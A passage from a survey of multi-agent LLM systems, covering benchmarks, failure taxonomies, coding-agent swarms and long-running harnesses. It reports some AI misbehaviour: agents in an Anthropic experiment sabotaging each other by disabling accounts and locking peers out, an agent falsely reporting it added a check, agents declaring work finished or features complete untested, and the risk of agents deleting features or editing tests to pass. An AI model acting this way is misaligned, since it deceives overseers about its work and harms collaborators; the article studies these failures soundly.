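Financial analysis gained most. Its score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team under an orchestrator, the 80.8% relative gain that Kim and colleagues highlight. The single agent searched for merger news, then for company filings, and ran short of budget before it had looked at much of either. In the team, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered the filings, and a third covered the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The debate design scored nearly as high, at 60.9%, and was the best design on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%), though by small margins.

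In PlanCraft, there is nothing to gain from dividing the work. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third did anything useful, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to tasks whose steps must be done in order. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, though, a simple chain of steps consists entirely of bridges, so it is easy to cut. Cutting it doesn't help here because the three steps produce almost no text to keep out of any agent's context, and each cut still requires messages.

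Those messages use up part of a fixed budget. Every system had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, which the agents in a team had to share. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Some of the loss on PlanCraft may therefore come from agents having too few tokens left for reasoning, and a larger budget might reduce it. These tasks are also too short for fresh contexts to help much. According to Anchan and Sen's crossover model, splitting helps only when a task is long enough.

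The coding results agree in direction with Yuan and colleagues'. On SWE-bench Verified, all four team designs scored lower than the single agent, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents scored 0.6 points higher than the single agent, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Each combination covered only 20 tasks from these two benchmarks, so an individual score is uncertain by about 20 points either way, though the averages across eight models are less uncertain.

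### More agents and deeper hierarchies

Yuan and colleagues varied SAIGE's limit on the number of agents, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Most agents allowed | Deep Research Bench II | Input tokens, millions | AgentIF-OneDay | Input tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.49 | 2,805 | 53.57 | 189 |
| 2 | 51.18 | 2,578 | 62.46 | 165 |
| 3 | 54.95 | 2,694 | 69.27 | 172 |
| 4 | 55.23 | 2,745 | 71.80 | 185 |
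| 5 | 52.94 | 3,913 | 67.32 | 239 |
| 6 | 53.74 | 6,312 | 64.02 | 352 |

Both scores peaked at four agents. Yuan and colleagues point out that a task with 2.82 bridges divides into three or four parts, so a fifth agent has no natural part. This explanation fits AgentIF-OneDay well, but on the research benchmark the score rises again from five agents to six, which suggests that random variation can move it by nearly a point. Yuan and colleagues had also chosen the limit of four after pilot runs with SAIGE, so the main results show SAIGE at a favourable setting, although TDAG and DynTaskMAS had their best balance of score and cost at the same limit.

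Letting subagents create further subagents lowered scores. With four agents in total, a second level lowered the AgentIF-OneDay score from 71.80 to 66.39, and a third lowered it to 63.17. The research score barely changed with a second level (54.88) but fell to 52.21 with a third.

The experiment closest to a test of context loss switched off the lookup of stored results. Scores fell from 71.80 to 66.22 on AgentIF-OneDay and from 55.23 to 53.54 on the research benchmark. Agents also read 28% and 47% more input, respectively, so passing information only when an agent needs it seems to reduce both token use and errors. Fixing the plan before work began lowered the AgentIF-OneDay score by 2.9 points but barely changed the score on the research benchmark, whose tasks are more alike.

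Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that the best number varied by model, so four is not a general optimum. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate peaked with fewer agents, and the gains with an orchestrator tapered off after five. When they mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse in all three model families. Pairing an expensive planner with cheaper searchers, as Anthropic recommends, may still save money, but this result suggests that the searchers' ability limits what a good plan can achieve.

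### Predicting when a team will help

Google's January 2026 announcement of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), made bolder claims than the published paper. It described 180 combinations on four benchmarks, without SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It also presented a formula that predicts performance from properties of the task and the team, with an R² (the share of the variation in results that the formula explains) of 0.513. In the published paper, which used all six benchmarks, R² was 0.373 on results that Kim and colleagues had held back when fitting the formula, or 0.413 with a better measure of model ability.

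Most of that comes from the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, since a formula containing only these three reaches 0.360. Adding everything Kim and colleagues measured about how the teams worked, such as overhead, message frequency and duplicated effort, raises the figure by about 0.01, far less than it varies between held-out portions of the data.

Both versions report that the formula picks the best design in 87% of cases. These cases came from benchmarks that had also supplied data for fitting the formula, although the January version called them "unseen task configurations", which sounds like new kinds of work. The later version calls them held-out configurations and refers to choosing a design within a domain. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, they found it difficult to predict success rates on it. The 87% figure is therefore useful to someone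 who already has results for similar tasks, but much less informative about an unfamiliar task.

The January post also reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator cuts this to 4.4 times. The post described the figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but the preprint defines it as a measure of extra computation caused by failures between agents, estimated from run records. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times.

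Neither error amplification (p = 0.66) nor overhead (p = 0.61) had a statistically significant effect on success after accounting for the other factors; researchers usually require p below 0.05. Neither was significant in combination with the number of tools either (p = 0.33 and 0.21). January's claim that having many tools makes coordination disproportionately harmful has also weakened, because the effect is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Error amplification is still significantly linked to performance in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.03). But each design has one value for error amplification, applied to all six benchmarks, so the formula can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the designs.

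The single agent's score was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. Above about 45%, additional agents are unlikely to help, though the published paper calls this a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations (94%) of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. With 20 tasks each, however, it is often unclear whether a team helped. Chance also produces part of the pattern, because a lucky single agent scores high and makes any team look worse by comparison. The threshold has exceptions, since debate on Workbench beat single agents that averaged 62.9%. Using the rule does at least require a developer to test a single agent first, which takes little effort.

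### A split designed by an expert

Dividing a suitable task well can help far more than these averages suggest. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 588 problems from real share prices. Each problem gives a month of prices for several companies and lists what two to six investors bought and sold. Each investor has one trade left to complete, and the question is which investor could have reached a given profit first (or last), and on what date. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another.

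Their expert-designed system uses a model to turn the question into a structured list of investors, targets and rules. For each investor, one agent finds the relevant prices and another calculates the profit from those prices alone. An ordinary Python program passes the results along, runs the investors in parallel and picks the winner. For comparison, a single model answered each question five times and the researchers took the most common answer.

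| Model | Single model, five answers | Cost | Expert split | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |

GPT-5's gain of almost 40 points is far larger than the variation between runs, which was under one point, but GPT-4o's gain of half a point is within that variation. GPT-4o kept failing at the individual lookups and calculations, so organising them better didn't help. Anchan and Sen give the same reason in terms of their model, in which a fresh context can remove failures caused by a long history but not those that occur even in a short one.

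The cause of GPT-5's gain is less clear. Jwalapuram and colleagues call the task context-heavy and mention more than 50,000 tokens of prices, yet they report an average prompt of about 4,300 tokens. If the prompts were that short, reducing the context each agent had to read can't explain much of the gain. The program also handled the coordination and the final comparison, which models might otherwise get wrong. A single agent that could write and run its own Python code might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not test one. They also knew the form of every question before they designed the split, just as Anchan and Sen knew what a ledger note had to contain.

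Six frameworks that design or select their own teams did much worse than the experts. Only three of their results on the financial task were significantly better than the single model's. The largest gain, with GPT-OSS-120B, was 6.6 points at five times the cost. With GPT-5, one framework cost $9,239 and scored 33.8%, far below the single model. Results were similar on existing benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 83.9% for $67 by voting among five answers, while the best framework scored 81.6% for $126. The exception was hard mathematics, where one framework raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at eleven times the cost.

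Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the teams did not divide the work. In one framework, GPT-5 agents with supposedly different expertise agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Another framework searched for good designs, and half of its 14 final designs sent the same prompt three times and took a vote. Results from these systems are evidence about the value of repeated attempts. The agents had little context to lose at a handoff because none of them handed over part of a task.

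### Instructions that specify what a subagent needs

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' packages of instructions fall between an expert's fixed program and a team that invents its own plan. Some of the packages have a specified input and output, including one that converts a security scanner's report into a table. Its description lists the required inputs, which are the report's location, the severity filter and the columns to include, and specifies the output as a list of records with eight named fields. The main agent therefore doesn't have to guess what to put in the assignment.

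With such packages, using subagents instead of a single context helped small models most. This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's failure on the financial task. A likely explanation is that small models could carry out the individual steps once they had a written procedure, while GPT-4o could not do its steps reliably even in isolation. The test favoured tasks known to be solvable, since Piriyakulkij and colleagues had such packages for only 64 of the 87 tasks in the SkillsBench benchmark.

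They then added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the starting context. Accuracy fell with both methods, but less with subagents. With stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex, subagents shortened the longest context on over 80% of tasks. Weaker models often showed no reduction, apparently because their single-context runs ended before the context grew long.

In a further test with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers arranged the packages in a hierarchy. The best results came when the main agent chose a package in its own context and started a subagent only to carry it out. Choosing a package requires knowledge of the whole task, but a subagent can carry out one with a clear input and output using only the information that the package's description asks for.

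### How many failures come from missing information

All these benchmarks show whether a team failed, but not whether an agent lacked a fact that someone else had. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to sort failures by cause in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, but the teams they studied used older models such as GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. They and a group of expert annotators examined the work of seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks and derived 14 types of failure, known as MAST. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, puts the later collection at 1,600 records and the frameworks' failure rates at between 41% and 87%. Models have improved so much since then that these rates are out of date, but the proportions of each failure type still give a rough idea of what can go wrong.

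Meiklejohn gives the shares of the three most common types, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives most of the other shares. It presents them as rates for its own agents, but they fit Meiklejohn's figures exactly. The table groups the types by whether the agent lacked information.

| Cause | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Information clearly missing | Withholding information (0.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%) | 3.0% |
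| Information possibly missing | Not asking for clarification (6.8%), repeating finished steps (15.7%) | 22.5% |
| Instructions or stopping rules | Disobeying the task (11.8%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) | 24.2% |
| Failure to use what the agent had | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), ignoring another agent (1.9%) | 22.5% |
| Poor checking | Stopping too early (6.2%), approving wrong results (9.1%) | 15.3% |
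| Mixed | Losing the conversation history, disobeying a role, missing or incomplete checks | 12.5% |

Context loss clearly accounts for 3% of the failures. Counting all repeated steps and unasked questions, plus the whole mixed group, would raise this to 38%, which is surely too high because agents also repeat steps that are still in their context. Instructions and stopping rules account for at least 24%, though an agent disobeying a clear instruction doesn't show that the specification was poor. Faulty checks account for 15% to 28%, depending on how much of the mixed group consists of missing checks. In these older teams, poor instructions and poor checks together probably caused more failures than missing information did.

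The proportions may differ for today's subagents with separate contexts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agent teams studied for MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that restarted conversations, lost history and repeated steps require such a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Other forms of missing information should become more common with separate contexts, because an agent can't see what the others know.

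Annotators may also overlook context loss, since a fact that nobody mentioned doesn't appear in the record. If the refund subagent sends 2000 to a bank that expects euros and its tests pass, an annotator would probably blame the tests. Yuan and colleagues describe a case that looks in the record like two agents stuck in a loop, and they could identify it as context loss only by reconstructing the dependencies. The task was to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. One agent configured the build without the simulator's memory layout, which the team had found at an earlier step. Another agent tested the result, saw it fail and asked for a new build. The two kept repeating this, changing settings that had nothing to do with the fault.

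Kim and colleagues also counted omissions, a related error in which an agent fails to use established information that its current step requires. The omission rate was 15.8 to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent agents, 8.3% under an orchestrator and 11.2% with debate. Splitting the work therefore did not raise the rate, and agents that compared their work made fewer omissions. A single agent still has the earlier material in its context, so its omissions are mostly failures to use information rather than context loss.

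Meiklejohn reports that adding a check of the overall objective improved results by 15.6% in the MAST study. Checks matter with newer models too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that agents using Gemini 3 Flash had approved wrong results in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of this gap is inevitable, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed a faulty check. But half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs also contained a wrong approval, so the agents must often have recovered from the error later or succeeded in spite of it.

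## Many coding agents in one repository

On large programming projects, developers now let dozens or hundreds of agents change the same code at once. The code sits in a repository, which stores the project's files and every saved change, called a commit. Each agent usually edits its own copy and then merges its commits into the shared version. The agents may never read each other's assignments or histories, so they learn much of what they know about each other's work from the code itself.

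### Two agents, two compatible features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add one feature. For example, one agent adds support for editable images to the code that saves data, while the other adds backups to that same code. Each agent reads only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the library, but it can message its partner at any time.

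Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so the features can always coexist. In 77.3% of tasks, though, their separate solutions for the two features conflict. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes, with a small model resolving any conflicts that concern only formatting, and then runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent got both descriptions and implemented both features.

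Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The benchmark suits a single agent because Khatua and colleagues modelled its tasks on changes of fewer than 200 lines, which are too short for fresh contexts to help much.

On 46 tasks that were easier than average, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some of this drop would be expected, because more features have to work at once. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four, both higher than the observed rates.

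### Messages that prevented collisions but not failures

The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. With four of the five models, messaging significantly reduced the number of conflicting edits. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But messaging made no statistically significant difference to how often both features worked.

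Agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use. The checkout and invoice agents in the online shop could fail the same way if they agreed on who edits which file but never discussed rounding.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when a direct question went unanswered. Only this last group clearly involves context loss. In the largest group, the partner's plan was already in the agent's context but didn't change what the agent wrote. These shares are rough because they come from only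 50 runs, but they suggest that delivering more messages would fix only a minority of the failures.

In one broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't find out, because the two copies stayed separate until the end. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the largest group of failures. Models learn not to rely on claims they can't verify, which is sensible with an unknown user but leads an agent to disregard a partner's true reports. They didn't test this explanation. They suggest that agents paste the exact form of a function they have agreed on, so that both can build against it.

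### Newer models in groups of up to 80

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger test with newer models, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web, using a shared repository and a forum. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

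Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared editing. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, changed little. Merge rate doesn't measure quality, and all the games were bad. Avoiding each other's files is reasonable when features are separate, but it wouldn't work in CooperBench, where both features often need the same code.

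Anthropic also tested how well agents pool scattered facts. Groups of four agents could discuss two options, such as two job candidates, before voting for one. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the facts lowered even the best model's accuracy by about 15 points.

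In another experiment, Anthropic asked each of three agents to convert the same program to a different programming language. None of the agents knew what the others had been told to do, and at first none knew about the others at all. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

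### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

Agents can also coordinate without messages if the repository contains enough guidance. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

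An average session cost about $10 and generated about 70,000 tokens, but the finished program has only about 50 lines per session. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini's harness, which had no orchestrator, split the work across successive sessions as well as parallel ones.

To claim a task, an agent saved a small text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, blocked the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the file. These files prevented duplicate work, but they showed only that an agent was working on a task, not how it was approaching it.

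Carlini also told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. An agent stuck on a bug would often maintain a list of remaining tasks and failed approaches, which saved later agents from repeating those approaches.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests, because agents without an orchestrator will work on whatever the tests show to be broken. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file, so that they didn't fill an agent's context. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own change had broken something, but the samples differed between agents so that together they still covered all the tests.

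This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing independently, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent chose a different open-source program to compile.

### One bug for all sixteen

The arrangement stopped working when the 16 agents tried to compile Linux, because this was one huge task instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so together they made no more progress than one would have.

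Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already handles Linux correctly. Linux consists of thousands of files that can be compiled separately, so a new test compiled most of them with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again until it had narrowed down the fault.

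Suppose a system has 1,000 files and the new compiler mishandles ten of them. If the compiler is given all 1,000, every agent gets the same failure. If it is given a random 50, the sample contains none of the ten bad files about 60% of the time and exactly one about 30% of the time. Different agents then tend to find different bugs, so they can work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Testing files one at a time would miss these faults, so the agents needed a further search to find the pairs.

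Carlini, not the agents, found this new way to divide the work. The method also requires a trusted program that already does the same job, which developers of a new product usually don't have.

### Fixes that broke other things

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic checks on every commit and enforced them more strictly, which made it easier for the agents to test their work. But when he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke something else.

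Carlini's explanation is that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Context loss may also have contributed, since agents in late sessions had to change code whose design they could learn only from the files and notes. Separating the two causes would require retrying some of the failed changes with agents that are given the reasons for the design.

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near the quality of an expert's. The compiler calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

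### Why equal agents failed at Cursor

Cursor also began with agents of equal status when it tried to build a web browser from scratch, but abandoned that arrangement. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes a group of agents that coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before editing. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

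Cursor then dropped the lock and instead rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult ones. No agent took responsibility for a large feature from start to finish.

Carlini's agents, which had equal status, may have done better because each created a separate file for its own task, so they didn't have to wait for access to a shared one. The compiler tests also gave them a steady supply of clear tasks, whereas anyone building a browser has to decide what it needs next. The models and projects differed too, so the comparison is inconclusive.

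Separating the roles solved most of Cursor's coordination problems, but only after several attempts. *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Lin's longer account, describes one version that followed a fixed plan and had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent planned, researched, reviewed and merged. It became overloaded, stopped delegating properly and declared the work finished too early.

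In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the repository, with no information about the larger system. It then sends the planner that requested the task a note covering what it did, its findings, its concerns and any departures from the assignment.

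These notes let one worker's discoveries reach the others. Yan found that Devin's child agents don't share discoveries by default. The planner still has to identify which other workers need each discovery.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could hold up all the agents, and many left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, the error rate stayed low and roughly constant, and Lin proposes a clean-up before each release. Carlini tightened the checks instead, but waiting does less harm with 16 agents than with hundreds.

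The browser project ran for about a week, peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour and produced more than a million lines of code. Willison wrote, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the project at first had failing automated checks and no build instructions, though it could be built later. Lin has since written that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

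### The same tests with six times the code

Cursor's next experiment gives better evidence about code quality. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the old system with a revised one at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to SQLite's code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers and didn't tell the agents that this test existed.

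| Measure | Old system | Revised system |
|---|---|---|
| Test score at four hours, four combinations of models | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Separate packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

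In the last two rows, the first model planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. Cursor paused the old Grok 4.5 run before the two-hour mark, so its score is not from a full four hours.

With Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote six and a half times as much code. Its planners often built the same thing in different places, with no information about each other. The Grok 4.5 run produced three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Tests of the answers can't reveal this duplication, but anyone who later changes how the program handles SQL may have to change it in three places. Line counts are only a rough guide to maintainability, though. A direct test would be to have new agents or programmers modify both versions, then compare the time they took and the bugs they introduced.

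Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Planners now make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that the same question isn't decided in two parts of the project. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor also used reviewers with different amounts of context. Some saw the worker's full history, some only its output and some only the codebase. No type caught everything, and Lin suspects that combining them helped a lot to keep quality high.

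### An operating system in eight days

By November 2026, groups of agents had grown to more than 1,000. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* (2026), an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create a prototype operating system, and a group of that size wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system starts on a laptop. It has its own kernel (the core program that controls the machine), disk, keyboard and network drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer.

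The parts work together well enough for the system to start and run, which is a much harder test than checking each one separately. But when CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had released neither the source code nor an installable copy, so outsiders could not judge how clean or secure the code was, or how much of it was duplicated, a problem in Cursor's old system.

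These projects also don't show how a single agent would have done with the same model, harness and budget. Carlini and Anthropic report no such run. Cursor's early attempts to build the browser with one agent used a different harness and much less computation. In the SQLite experiment, Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but that phrase probably means one model filled both roles, and Lin graded those runs only informally.

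A fair comparison would be expensive and slow, but worth making, because speed is the most obvious advantage of a large group of agents and may be the only one. In one commercial example, 64 instances of Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in another programming language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026).

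### Models trained to work together

Khatua and colleagues occasionally saw pairs of agents divide the work precisely or negotiate a single plan, and they proposed training models to do this reliably. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them messaging tools and encouraging them to reach goals together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026). Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them.

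This training addresses the gap that Yan blamed for Devin's poor communication, but its effect on coding is hard to isolate. In September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown gives less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of the rest to the model's strength. OpenAI didn't test whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because such runs cost too much.

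Ethan Mollick, who studies management, argues in the newsletter One Useful Thing that better models have largely removed the need for people to design how agents cooperate. Software work also offers some support for this. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that when 1,000 agents on an early version of Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, their lead set up a shared task database in the first ten minutes. But mathematics has an unusually clear test of success. Mollick admits not knowing how self-organised agents handle long, unglamorous work, and most software maintenance is work of that kind.

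### How many agents are worth running

Adding agents to a large group mostly speeds up the work. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the largest improvement between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains after that. A group of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up with more time.

The philosopher Toby Ord has used a measure from economics, λ, to estimate how quickly the benefit of adding agents shrinks. A group of n agents works n^λ times as fast as one agent, so λ = 1 means that they never get in each other's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. Ten agents would then work three to five times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents 32 to 126 times as fast, with each of the 1,000 contributing only 3 to 13% of what it could do alone. The estimate isn't specific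 to coding, and λ will be lower where agents keep needing the same files.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found evidence that teams of agents can improve results as well as save time. On some benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and a team finished one task that no single agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Carlini's compiler was also this kind of task.

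In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the optimum. But an average per agent can fall simply because more agents share the work. Total tokens rose with every increase in group size, so a single agent used the fewest. The scaling test didn't measure the quality of the applications or the time they took to build, which are the usual reasons for adding agents.

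### What the code does not record

A repository preserves the current code, its earlier versions and whatever agents have written in notes and comments. Tests record how the code should behave, and they can catch mistakes even if an agent never reads them. In the shop, a test could check that a refund of €20 sends the bank the number 20. If an agent later changed the refund code to use cents, like the rest of the shop's code, the test would fail and reveal the mistake, even if that agent had never read the bank's documentation.

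However, the test doesn't include the reason for the number, so the agent can't tell whether the bank requires euros or somebody forgot to update the test after the conversion. The agent might therefore "correct" the test and keep the bug. A one-line comment about the bank would prevent this.

Cursor's revised system relies on such comments. An agent may change central code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining the change. Code that depends on the old version then no longer compiles, so the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt their parts. Planners record larger decisions in shared design documents. Code based on a decision must reference the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners make contradictory decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

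Rejected alternatives are easier to lose. If an agent tries an approach and drops it before committing anything, the approach leaves no trace in the code, and a later agent may try it again. Carlini's agents kept lists of failed approaches for this reason. Cursor's agents record surprising discoveries for their successors in a folder called the Field Guide, and the harness puts the folder's index into every new agent's context. A length limit keeps the index from taking up too much space, but it means agents have to predict which discoveries others will need. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no figures.

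Agents can't recover a requirement from any of these records if nobody stated it, however careful their notes are. Cursor assumed that its browser would be reasonably fast, but the agents prioritized speed enough only after Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits. They also used outside libraries for parts that Cursor wanted them to write themselves, until Cursor listed the forbidden libraries in a later run. Lin blames the original specification for the design of the first simple browser, which could not be extended into a full one.

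## One long task passed through successive context windows

A single agent also has to rely on files and notes when a project is too long for its context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for such projects that combines a progress file with the repository's version history.

### A chat website built over many sessions

Early attempts at test projects such as a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, failed in three ways, according to a summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Agents tried to do too much at once, ran out of context partway through, and left broken code with no explanation. Later sessions found a partly working product and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

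In the harness, the first session therefore prepares the project instead of building it. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* explains that this initializer agent listed more than 200 features of the website and marked them all as failing. The initializer also set up the version history and the progress file. Every later session starts from a different prompt, which asks for limited progress and a written update. According to JR Academy's guide to such harnesses, the initializer and the later coding agents can run on the same model.

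Suppose one of these sessions has to add image uploads. The agent reads the progress file and the latest commits, starts the website with a prepared script, and checks that a user can still send a message. If that fails, it repairs the fault first, because new code could hide it. The agent then builds the upload feature and tests it in a browser. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied browser automation tools for this. If the image arrives, the agent marks the feature as passing, commits the code and adds a few lines to the progress file, after which the harness can discard the agent's context.

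The list helps prevent an agent from stopping early, since it is unlikely to conclude that the project is finished while 140 features are still marked as failing. This only works if later sessions don't rewrite the list, because an agent could otherwise make the project look finished by deleting features. Working on one feature per session makes the context less likely to run out before that feature is done.

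The progress file can also list failed approaches, as the notes of Carlini's agents did. In a post about long scientific computing tasks, Anthropic recommends recording why each approach failed. In one sample entry, the agent notes that a numerical method was unsuitable for a set of equations and names the method that replaced it.

### When newer models no longer needed a fresh start

Anthropic's early harness cleared the context between sessions partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this context anxiety. Compaction didn't fix it, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. A new agent with an empty context and a handoff note did better.

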